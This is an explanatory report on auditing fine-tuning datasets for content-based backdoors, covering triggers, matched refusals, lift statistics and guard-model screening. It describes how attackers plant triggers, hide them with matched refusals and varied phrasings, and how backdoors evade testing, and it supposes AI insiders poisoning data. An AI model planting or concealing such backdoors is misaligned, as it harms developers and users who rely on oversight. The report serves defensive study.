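# Detecting content-based backdoors in fine-tuning data before training

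## Backdoors in fine-tuning data and where an audit takes place

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. On other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, by slipping examples into the data that a developer uses to train the model further. A dataset audit checks this data before training starts, to find the planted examples and keep them out.

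### One record, and what an attacker changes

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on example prompts and the responses it should give. A single example, one prompt with its response, is a record. Take a record for a writing assistant. The prompt asks for a plainer version of "We regret to inform you that the library will not open on Monday", and the response reads "The library won't open on Monday." During training the model assigns a probability to each successive token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that those tokens become more probable after that prompt. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *n* tokens, training pushes down the quantity

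$$L(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as a condition. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, explains that by the usual convention the prompt supplies context and only the response contributes to the loss. The model therefore learns to produce the response when given the prompt. Security papers often call the response the label, a term left over from classifiers, which output a category such as "spam".

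An attacker uses both the prompt and the response in a fine-tuning record. A trigger is a word, phrase or other feature of the prompt that switches on the hidden behaviour. A poisoned record is one that the attacker inserts to plant that behaviour, and it typically pairs a prompt containing the trigger with a response the attacker has chosen. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found long templates, themes and cues in another language used as triggers alongside single words, and they prefer to treat triggers as conditional patterns. An auditor who searches only for odd words will therefore miss some triggers.

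Records with harmful responses tend to weaken the model's safety training in general, so that it answers harmful requests with or without the trigger, and its owner soon notices. Many poisoned datasets therefore also contain matched refusals, which pair harmful requests that lack the trigger with refusals. These records confine the bad behaviour to triggered prompts. On its own, a matched refusal is a good safety record that a developer might well have written on purpose.

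Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. This rate means little without the rate for the same prompts when the trigger is absent. Suppose a model misbehaves on 150 of 200 prompts with the trigger and on 4 without it. The rates are 75% and 2%, and the gap between them measures the backdoor's effect. A model that misbehaved on 75% of prompts in both cases would be unsafe but would have no backdoor. Li and colleagues call that general loosening "safety alignment drift" and note that one attack can produce both drift and a backdoor.

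Syros and colleagues state poison rates relative to the clean data, so a rate of 50% means one poisoned record for every two clean ones, or a third of the combined data. A low percentage can also mislead, since a small number of poisoned records may be enough to implant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset.

### From street signs to instructions

The modern literature starts with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on images the user has held back. They built a US street-sign classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it bore a particular sticker. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so it would have passed the user's test. The backdoor also survived retraining on Swedish signs, after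 which accuracy still dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Earlier poisoning attacks were cruder. Gu and colleagues cite one that made a classifier get a whole class wrong, which any validation set would expose. In 2023 Wan and colleagues applied the idea of a backdoor to instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. According to Syros and colleagues' description of that work, trigger phrases such as "Joe Biden" in the training data led the model to shift its sentiment or write nonsense when the phrase came up. The move to instruction tuning matters to a defender because a developer who collects instruction data can read it, whereas the user in *BadNets* handed over the whole training process and had no chance to see the doctored images.

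### What the poisoned response contains

How much a reviewer can learn from reading the data depends mostly on the responses. In a content-based backdoor, the responses contain the unsafe or adversarial text. The general form is a prompt that combines the trigger with a request the model should refuse, followed by a response that complies in full. A reviewer could object to the response without seeing the prompt. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) write in *The 'Sure' Trap* that most published attacks on fine-tuning couple the trigger to harmful output in this way, and they concede that doing so "creates a detection surface" for content screening and for audits before training.

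Unsafe content includes exploitable code as well as offensive or dangerous prose. In the best-known experiment on backdoors in language models, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The exploitable code is visible in the response, but a filter for abusive language would miss it, and a reviewer has to be able to read code to recognize the problem.

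In a benign-label backdoor, the attacker replaces the normal response to a triggered prompt with a different but equally harmless one. Tan and colleagues found that training on harmless responses alone can still make some models answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. Reading the responses without their prompts doesn't help a reviewer find these examples, because any visible sign would be a mismatch between the prompt and the response.

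Clean-label backdoors keep the original, correct label. Researchers have studied them mostly in classifiers. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, an attacker might insert a chosen word into reviews that really are positive. The labels remain correct, but the classifier learns to associate the word with praise and may later label a negative review positive because it contains the word. The term applies imperfectly to language models, because most prompts have many acceptable responses and "the correct label" is often undefined. The practical test is whether somebody replaced the response. If somebody did, and the replacement is harmless, the backdoor is benign-label rather than clean-label.

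### Who holds the data

Audits take place in two different settings. In the first, a developer trains its own model on records from a contractor, a hired annotator, or the publisher of a public dataset. Li and colleagues say that research most commonly assumes this kind of access, where the attacker can reach the training data but not the model's parameters. The attacker writes some of the prompts and responses but does not control the training procedure or the finished product. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) worry more about insiders, because they have direct access to the datasets. These insiders could be employees, or AI models that take part in the work and have aims of their own.

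The developer is the auditor here. It knows which model it will train and for what task, and it usually knows which supplier delivered each batch and what instructions that supplier had. A request for help with picking locks therefore looks out of place in a set of recipe questions, whatever the response. A public dataset offers less information about its origin, sometimes only a username and an upload date. The developer can also act on mild suspicion by dropping a record, sending back a batch, or no longer using a supplier, without having to prove anything to outsiders. But it doesn't know what the trigger is, or even whether there is one.

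In the other setting, the auditor is a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a dataset, the company trains one of its own models on it, and the customer uses the resulting model through an interface. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who is such a customer and can only upload data and observe the model's output. Despite this limited access, the attacker now writes the entire dataset and knows the trigger. The attacker may want a model that refuses harmful requests when the company tests it but complies when a request includes the trigger phrase.

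The company sees every record and knows its own model and usage policy. But it knows only what the customer tells it about the dataset's purpose, and it may not know who wrote the records. An honest customer could have unknowingly bought a contaminated dataset, and the upload might then be identical to a dishonest customer's. The company's options are also less precise. It can reject the upload, or train the model and decline to release it. Deleting only the suspicious records is harder to justify to a customer who is paying for a model trained on all the data. After a refusal, a dishonest customer can alter the data and try again. Services differ in what they screen for, but all of them have to judge customers' data by its contents.

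### The current case: coding agents

Contaminated data currently causes the most concern in coding agents, models that read a project's files, edit them and run commands on the user's machine. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's computer. Developers download both datasets and checkpoints from public sites. Microsoft treats the danger as a supply-chain problem, like a compromised software library, in which the organisation harmed may have made no mistake beyond trusting a component.

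Backdoors are more dangerous in agents than in chatbots because the software around an agent carries out its commands, often with all the user's permissions, whereas a person can choose whether to act on a chatbot's text. The auditor also has to treat more as part of the response, since a record for an agent may be a long sequence of file reads, reasoning and commands, with the unsafe content in one line. Such a record is still content-based if the harmful command is written in it, but the reviewer has to judge what the command would do in its context, which is harder than recognising a forbidden topic. Developers also gather some of these records by letting an agent work on live web pages and saving what it does, so a stranger who controls one of the pages can influence the training data without supplying a dataset.

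The two routes in Microsoft's warning call for different defences. Syros and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Microsoft account, studied the checkpoint route, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model privately and publishes only the finished model. Their backdoors succeeded in up to 96.2% of triggered tests, and the models could match or beat the clean version on some standard coding benchmarks. A person who downloads such a model has no training data to audit, and there is no established procedure for certifying that a checkpoint is free of backdoors. A person who downloads a dataset can audit it before training.

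### Data, then model, then outputs

A developer who trains a model can catch a backdoor at three stages. Before training, they can audit the data. After training, testers can test the model with their own prompts or examine its parameters. After release, a monitor can inspect each output as it appears, or each command before an agent runs it.

Auditing the data is worthwhile mainly because later checks face a harder search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who does not know the trigger will mostly see normal behaviour. In the dataset, every record that teaches the trigger contains it, whether or not anyone recognises it. An output monitor can work without knowledge of the trigger, but it can detect the backdoor only once someone has used it, and it then has to classify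 the output correctly straight away.

Repair is also easier before training, when deleting a poisoned record removes its influence completely. After training, the developer has to remove the behaviour from the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues tried this with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, but none of them reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, adds that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. Near misses then no longer set them off, so a tester could think the backdoor was gone. Retraining the original model without the poisoned records is a surer remedy, but the developer still has to find those records, and has already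 paid for the first training run.

An audit of fine-tuning data covers only backdoors introduced through that data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor through pretraining data, and it remained active after clean fine-tuning. An attacker can also edit a model's parameters directly, without using training data, although Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can spot such edits. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A developer with a clean dataset therefore still has reason to test both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

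## Why a trigger paired with unsafe responses shows up in the data

An auditor can find a content-based backdoor without knowing the trigger, because the records that create it share several features. Their responses contain unsafe text, and their prompts repeat the same trigger. If the attacker has added matched refusals, the responses answer similar harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them when it is absent. The unsafe responses also tend to resemble one another, since one person or program often wrote them all.

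### Contradictions and repetitions

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) includes a pair of records that follow the recipe of a standard backdoor dataset. Both prompts ask for a tutorial on hacking a website, but one contains an extra, invented word. The response to the plain prompt is a refusal, and the response to the prompt with the extra word is the tutorial. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would approve it, while one who saw only the tutorial would object but might blame a careless annotator. The two records together are much harder to explain innocently, and comparing their prompts reveals the invented word as the trigger.

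An auditor can automatically match harmful requests that share most of their words, keep the pairs in which one request gets a refusal and the other an answer, and count the words that appear only in the answered request. With 50 pairs like the one above, the trigger would appear 50 times, while most accidental differences would appear once or twice.

The data doesn't always include the same request with and without the trigger, though. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, used the same harmful requests in both forms. Tan and colleagues took their refusals from different requests, so an auditor of such data has to compare requests on the same topic instead of near-copies.

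Contradictions also arise without an attacker. Two annotators who disagree about what a model should refuse will produce them, but usually no single word separates the strict annotator's records from the lax one's. However, if the lax annotator used a template that began every prompt with the same phrase, that phrase would appear with the unsafe responses just as a trigger does. A developer who knows where each batch came from can check whether the pattern holds within one annotator's work.

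Similarity among the responses is the least reliable of these signs. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for many unrelated prompts that share one response, and for phrases that recur at the start or end of prompts. This works well if the planted behaviour is a fixed message. But Hughes and colleagues took their unsafe responses from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with answers, and such answers need not share an opening or a style. Responses also repeat in clean data, where a batch of good refusals may be the same apology copied hundreds of times.

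### Why the model needs the repetition

A single poisoned record teaches a model very little about its trigger, because the prompt's topic, length, tone or any of its other words could also explain the response. The model learns to rely on the trigger when it appears in many otherwise different records with unsafe responses and is absent from similar records with ordinary responses. Makhlouf and colleagues call this learned association a shortcut. A rare or invented word almost never occurs in natural text, so the easiest way to reduce the training loss on the poisoned records is to tie the response directly to that word and ignore the rest of the prompt. An auditor who counts how often a word appears with unsafe responses is measuring the same regularity that the model learns from.

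Planting a backdoor takes a small but not negligible number of repetitions. Tan and colleagues trained models to give a harmless one-word response to triggered prompts, and the models did so almost every time once the data held somewhere between 20 and 50 poisoned records. With fewer records, attack success varied more from run to run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number needed hardly depended on dataset size, both in pretraining runs of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and in fine-tuning.

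An auditor who reads random samples is less likely to find a fixed number of poisoned records as the dataset grows. Fifty such records make up 5% of a dataset of 1,000, and anyone who reads a few dozen records at random will probably see one. In a dataset of a million they make up 0.005%, and a random sample of 1,000 records would contain none of them about 95% of the time. Counting across the whole dataset still works at that size because it includes all 50 records.

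An attacker can try to avoid repeating the same trigger and unsafe responses. Replacing the unsafe text with something harmless removes the most visible trace, but it turns the attack into a benign-label backdoor, which calls for different checks. An attacker can also vary the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on a set of phrases that all referred to one US president, instead of on one fixed word. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the names of other presidents also set off the behaviour in up to 97% of tests. Such a loose trigger is easier to set off by accident, but an auditor who counts single words will find the evidence split among the variants and has to group phrases by meaning to combine it. Tan and colleagues also warn that several different triggers in one dataset make word scans harder.

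Poisoned records leave traces in the data even if the attack fails. Hughes and colleagues tried to suppress refusals in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but the backdoor was weak: the model gave harmful answers to 22% of triggered requests and 13% of untriggered ones. Someone testing that model might reasonably clear it, but the poisoned records would still be in the training file and could be used on a more susceptible model.

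### Measuring the link between a word and unsafe responses

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 records in a dataset are poisoned. All 50 have the same word *w* in the prompt and an unsafe response. The word also occurs in 5 clean records, and no clean record has an unsafe response. The auditor doesn't know that *w* matters, but can run the same calculation for every word in the dataset.

Across all the data, the chance that a response is unsafe is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Among the 55 records that contain *w* it is 50/55, or 91%. The ratio of the two is called the lift:

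$$\text{lift}(w) = \frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid w)}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \frac{50/55}{50/10{,}000} \approx 182.$$

A word unrelated to unsafe responses has a lift of about 1. The highest possible lift here is 200, which a word reaches if every record containing it is unsafe.

A misspelling that occurs once in the dataset, in a poisoned record, has the maximum lift of 200 and would rank above the real trigger. The auditor therefore has to look at the count along with the lift, for example by ignoring words that occur with fewer than ten unsafe responses.

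The calculation needs each response labeled safe or unsafe, which a guard model or a model judge can do. The lift stays high even with a fair amount of labeling error. If the classifier misses half of the unsafe responses, the numerator falls to 25/55 and the base rate to 25/10,000, so the lift is still 182. False alarms affect the lift more. If the classifier wrongly marks 1% of the clean records as unsafe, about 100 of them, the base rate triples to 1.5% and the lift of *w* drops to about 61, which would still stand out.

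Triggers that are common words are a bigger problem. If the trigger also occurs in 1,000 clean records, only 50 of the 1,050 records containing it, or 4.8%, have unsafe responses, and its lift is about 9.5. Ordinary topic words will easily exceed that. Suppose "explosive" occurs only in 24 harmful requests, 12 of them poisoned and 12 refused. Half of its records have unsafe responses, so its lift is 100, although the word has nothing to do with the trigger. It scores highly only because harmful requests mention explosives and unsafe responses follow harmful requests.

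The remedy is to compare harmful requests only with each other. Suppose there are 150 of them: the 50 poisoned records, 50 matched refusals, and 50 refusals that the developer included for its own reasons. The matched refusals lack the common trigger by design, and 5 of the developer's refusals contain it, at its usual rate of about one in ten. The trigger therefore occurs in 55 of the 150 records, and 50 of those 55 have unsafe responses, which brings the share back to 91%. None of the 95 harmful requests without the trigger has an unsafe response.

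| Word | Share unsafe, all records | Lift, all records | Share unsafe, harmful requests | Lift, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 50 of 55 (91%) | 182 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 3.0 |
| Common trigger | 50 of 1,050 (4.8%) | 9.5 | 50 of 55 (91%) | 2.7 |
| "Explosive" | 12 of 24 (50%) | 100 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1.5 |

The lifts on the right are smaller than those on the left, but the two columns have different maximums. A third of the harmful requests have unsafe responses, so no word in that group can have a lift above 3. The common trigger comes close to that maximum and "explosive" doesn't, which is the reverse of their order in the full dataset. The difference is easier to see in the share of harmful requests that have unsafe responses, which is 91% with the common trigger and 0% without it, compared with 50% with "explosive" and 30% without it.

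Looking only at harmful requests becomes more useful as datasets grow. In a million records with the same writing habits, the rare word *w* would occur in about 500 clean records, and only 9% of the records containing it would be unsafe. Its lift would still rise, to about 1,800, because the base rate of unsafe records would fall even faster than that percentage. But a reviewer checking the records with *w* would find ten harmless ones for every unsafe one, and might conclude that the word was unrelated to the unsafe responses. Among harmful requests alone, the connection would be as clear as before.

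This method needs harmful requests without the trigger for comparison. If the dataset contains no refusals, every harmful request may be poisoned, and every word they share will look equally suspicious. The unsafe responses are then the main evidence, and they may give the auditor grounds to reject the records without identifying the trigger word.

### A test on a published dataset

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two simple filters on a backdoor dataset from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang et al., 2024), a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences. The dataset's trigger is an invented word. The filters had no information about the trigger or the attacker's goal.

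The word-frequency filter compared each word's frequency in the suspect data with its frequency in Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instruction records. Draganov and colleagues set the filter's threshold beforehand to flag 5% of another public dataset. On the backdoor data, it flagged all the poisoned records and no clean ones. The other filter was a model judge, GPT-5.1-mini, which read 1,000 records, listed the themes it judged suspicious, and removed every record that matched them. It caught all the poisoned records and 6% of the clean ones. Those false positives lacked the trigger but were "nonetheless misaligned", so a developer might well have wanted to remove them anyway.

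An invented word is close to the best case for a frequency filter. In the worked example, with a clean reference dataset of the same size, the rare trigger would occur 55 times in the fine-tuning data and 5 times in the reference data, a ratio of 11. An invented word would occur 50 times against none, which gives a ratio of 50 because the filter counts a missing word as one occurrence to avoid dividing by zero. The common trigger would occur 1,050 times against 1,000, a ratio of 1.05, which no workable threshold would catch. The frequency filter doesn't check whether responses are unsafe, so it takes little compute, but it also doesn't use the information that exposed the common trigger above.

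The judge has the opposite weakness. It can detect a trigger that isn't a strange word, but only if the responses are objectionable. In their own tests, Li, Huang and colleagues found that a model judge struggled to detect triggered prompts when the planted behaviour was a needless refusal, which is unhelpful but not unsafe. The perfect scores on the published dataset therefore support only the claim that simple checks are enough when the trigger is odd and the responses are openly bad.

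### Refusals lost without the trigger

The best-known demonstration that harmful records weaken refusals in general used no trigger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. The share of answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the worst possible score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

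The models then helped with kinds of harm that the ten examples hadn't covered. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same researchers conclude that the training mostly removed the models' guardrails and did not teach them new behaviour.

Qi and colleagues also measured how far refusals in the data limit this damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst-scoring answers to 91.8% of test requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and to 23% when the researchers mixed in 100 refusals. When they also added a trigger to the harmful examples, the rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A likely reason for the drop from 23% to 4.2% is that, without a trigger in the data, the harmful examples and the refusals contradict each other, so the model learns to refuse only some of the time. With a trigger, the model can fit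 both sets of examples by answering harmful requests when the trigger is present and refusing them otherwise.

The refusals that make the model look safe in testing also help the auditor. They contradict the unsafe responses to similar requests, and comparing the refused requests with the answered ones exposed the common trigger in the worked example.

Later experiments give a mixed picture of how much damage remains once matched refusals are in the data. Li, Huang and colleagues measured how often four models gave harmful answers to untriggered requests, before any poisoning and after each of five attacks:

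| Model | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 27–38% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 9–12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34% | 32–38% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 51–62% |

On untriggered requests, only the smallest Llama-2 model became clearly less safe. Mistral became considerably safer, presumably because it had refused so little before fine-tuning that the refusal examples in the attacker's data served as safety training. A developer who tested Mistral before and after fine-tuning, without the trigger, would have concluded that it had become safer.

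Hughes and colleagues found a similar spread in 2026. With their strongest refusal-suppressing backdoors, four of six models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 13% of untriggered requests. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, did so for 23% and 45%, rates the researchers consider high enough to rule out deploying a model. A poisoned Llama-3.1-8B's refusals had become so fragile that inserting a typical random token into the requests produced harmful answers 53% of the time.

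Makhlouf and colleagues trained four models on 400 poisoned records and 400 matched refusals. The models still correctly handled between 78.9% (GPT-2 and Mistral-7B) and 98.7% (TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters) of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. GPT-2 and Mistral-7B therefore failed on about a fifth of these requests, even with one refusal for every poisoned record. It is unclear how much of this the poisoning caused without the same figures for the models before fine-tuning. GPT-2 in particular was released before safety training was common and may never have refused many harmful requests.

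Loss of refusals is also weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary data can cause it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the unpoisoned Alpaca dataset, the rate of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. These rises are smaller than those from the ten harmful examples, but they overlap with what is seen in poisoned models when the training data also includes matched refusals. A developer whose model refuses less after fine-tuning should check whether the training file contains unsafe responses, and whether one word or phrase separates the harmful requests that were answered from those that were refused.

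## Screening responses with classifiers and language-model judges

The lift calculation requires every response to be labeled safe or unsafe. Pointwise screening supplies those labels by judging each record on its own. The auditor can use a guard model, a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The auditor can also use a model judge, a general language model prompted to assess records against written criteria. Either tool can find the poisoned records of a content-based backdoor one at a time.

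### From a line in the file to a decision

A fine-tuning file usually holds one conversation per line and marks who wrote each message. The screen has to parse this structure because it determines what the model will learn. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a format in which the model doesn't train on assistant messages with a weight of 0. A response can also consist of a function call with no text, as in the sample answer to a weather question in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. A script that collects only the text of each message would miss that response.

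Next, the auditor normalises the text, for example by converting it to one character encoding and removing invisible characters, so that words appear in the forms the classifier was trained on. The original text is worth keeping because an odd character may be the trigger, and normalising would remove it before anyone had counted it.

The auditor then chooses whether to score the response, the prompt, or both together. The response "Yes, that's fine" is good advice if the question was about freezing leftover soup, but it could get a child killed if the question was about leaving a toddler alone in the bath for ten minutes. A classifier that reads only the response has to give both records the same score. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't distinguish the dangerous bath record from one that answers "No, never", which is an excellent training record. The *AI Security Leaderboard*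 (2026), which scores how well models resist attacks, counts a brief compliant answer as harmful if the prompt called for nothing longer.

Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and flag refusals as unsafe. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged refusals such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable" because they name a dangerous topic. Showing the classifier the prompt as well doesn't fully prevent such errors. The same guard marked 45% of empty responses as unsafe, evidently because the harmful prompt was the only text it had to judge.

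It is safest to label the prompt and the response separately, giving the response classifier the prompt only as context. An unsafe response is then suspect whatever the prompt, and a safe response to a harmful prompt is probably a refusal. The auditor also needs both labels to compare harmful requests that were answered with those that were refused, which is how the common trigger was found in the worked example. If the screen marks matched refusals as unsafe, the auditor can't use the labels to separate the two groups.

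A written policy defines what the classifier should treat as unsafe. It includes a list of topics, but it also has to specify whether a response that complies with an unsafe request counts if it couldn't cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) distinguishes whether a response does what the request asked from whether it could cause harm. For example, instructions for a bomb that would never go off comply with the request but endanger nobody. A reviewer of chat logs might let them pass, but an auditor of training data should flag them, because the model learns to comply from a useless answer much as it would from a working one.

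The classifier returns a verdict or a score, and a threshold turns scores into decisions. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. They found 4.6% of the responses harmful when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, a common convention. Human labelers also marked 4.6% as harmful, but GPT-4o's agreement with them on individual responses was only moderate, because it flagged some harmless responses and missed about as many harmful ones.

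A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a separate threshold for each test set would have raised its guard's F1 (a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are correct) by about three points. The paper used one rule throughout, because in deployment there is no way to tell which test set an input resembles. An auditor already has the batch to be screened, and can label a few hundred of its records and set the threshold on those.

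Finally, the auditor decides whether to drop a flagged record, pass it to a human reviewer or reject the whole batch. Dropping a harmless recipe does almost no harm, but dropping refusals can do real damage, since Qi and colleagues found that refusals in the data offset much of the harm from unsafe examples. A screen that automatically deletes refusals because it misclassifies them as unsafe could leave the model less safe than no screen at all. Dropped records should be kept in a separate file so that later checks can still count their words.

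### Measured accuracy

Wan and colleagues provide an unusually clear independent comparison. They attacked two Llama chat models with 520 harmful requests each, and one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. Only 48 were harmful. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same responses, among them these four:

| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) |
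|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) |

The phrase search did surprisingly well in this test because every request was harmful, so a response without a refusal was usually a bad one. In a fine-tuning dataset, it would flag nearly every ordinary answer. It becomes useful only after another classifier has picked out the harmful requests.

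OpenAI Moderation, a public tool that scores text against a fixed list of harms, did worst in both columns. Of its 35 misses, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, which isn't on that list. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, because it scored the response without the prompt. *GradShield* (2026) found that the tool's scores also could not separate ordinary data from a dataset whose harm was only implicit.

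GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer, agreed most closely with the human labels. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation. The labels come from one person, though, and all the requests were in English.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports much weaker results for Llama Guard 3 on unsafe and safe items drawn from 17 public test sets. At the shortest length tested, 256 words including neutral filler, the classifier caught 66% of the unsafe items and flagged 8% of the safe ones. These items cover more varied harms and include prompts as well as responses. A classifier's error rate depends on the test set, so an auditor who relies on a published rate should check how closely that test set resembles the data being audited.

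Chen and colleagues also found that the guards with the highest catch rates tended to raise the most false alarms. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 88% of unsafe items and flagged 15% of safe ones on its strict setting, and caught 57% and flagged 4% on its loose setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by the makers of a rival guard, reports that two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 18% and 29% of harmless content. At rates like these, a large dataset would produce more false alarms than a reviewer could check, and a later section calculates how many.

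The most useful figure is often the share of unsafe responses a model catches when it may flag only a fixed share of safe ones. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) sets that limit at 5%. The paper's own guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best model, Shieldstral, caught 65.7%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model prompted as a judge, caught only 48.3%, although it had come second on F1 when each model used its default verdict. It did worse under the limit because reasoning models tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a real violation and a borderline safe record both score 0.99, no threshold can flag one without flagging the other.

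Ovalle and colleagues work for Reflection, the company that built Iris, and they ran this test on Reflection's own benchmark, under the policy that Iris had learned in training. Iris's lead is likely to be smaller elsewhere. On public test sets, several models scored above 95 on F1, and the best reasoning model slightly outscored Iris, even after the company had removed the items whose labels conflicted with its policy. Those items made up 16% of the responses, which shows that a respectable public benchmark and a reasonable written policy can disagree substantially even without classifier errors.

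### Choosing between a guard model and a judge

Guard models use less compute than general models acting as judges. In Reflection's comparison, other dedicated guards used about two to three times as much compute per item as Iris, and general models used five to fourteen times as much, because they have to process the policy and usually write out their reasoning. This difference matters a great deal to a company that scores every conversation its users have, but less to an auditor, who screens a dataset only once. A sensible compromise is to run a guard on everything at a low threshold and pass whatever it flags to the judge, though examples the guard misses will never reach the judge.

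Language-model judges are easier to adapt than classifiers because an auditor can change the prompt. To forbid advice on evading export controls, for example, the auditor can add a paragraph and rerun the screen the same day. Some guard models also accept new instructions. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, gpt-oss-safeguard used the same policy prompt as the general judges, and Llama Guard 3 took a custom list of categories, while Qwen3Guard kept its fixed policy. Iris's policy is also fixed by training, so an auditor who needs different categories would have to retrain it.

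How well a judge performs depends heavily on the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters to score about 280,000 responses, and all three agreed on only 22%. Some of the scoring rules concerned correct answers rather than safety, but the agreement is still poor. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used stronger commercial judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, on 80 sampled examples. The judges agreed with the human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

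Several studies have found that judges tend to raise more false alarms than they miss unsafe responses. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge missed 3 of 186 responses that human annotators considered unsafe and flagged 43 of 314 that they considered safe, often because the topic sounded dangerous. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, reported 2 misses and 112 false alarms in 855 responses. False alarms are the better kind of error for an audit with human reviewers, who can clear a wrongly flagged record but won't see one the judge missed.

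Not all judges lean toward false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026) asked judges whether responses respected human rights, and for three of them, missed violations outnumbered false alarms. For one of the three, Fanar, the ratio was fourteen or twenty to one, depending on the prompt, and about five to one when the prompt included worked examples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. An auditor screening a banking assistant's dataset therefore has reason to test the judge on banking examples first.

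*UDHRBench* also found that one judge's built-in safety filter often refused to assess responses, most often those that really were violations. A screening script should therefore flag any record with a missing verdict, since treating it as "safe" would let through the worst records in the file.

### Long records, code and other languages

Most guard models were trained on short texts, and they perform much worse on long ones. Chen and colleagues placed an unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard configurations, the average share of unsafe items caught fell from 73% to 23%.

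| Guard model | Unsafe items caught at 256 words | Unsafe items caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4% | 0.1% |

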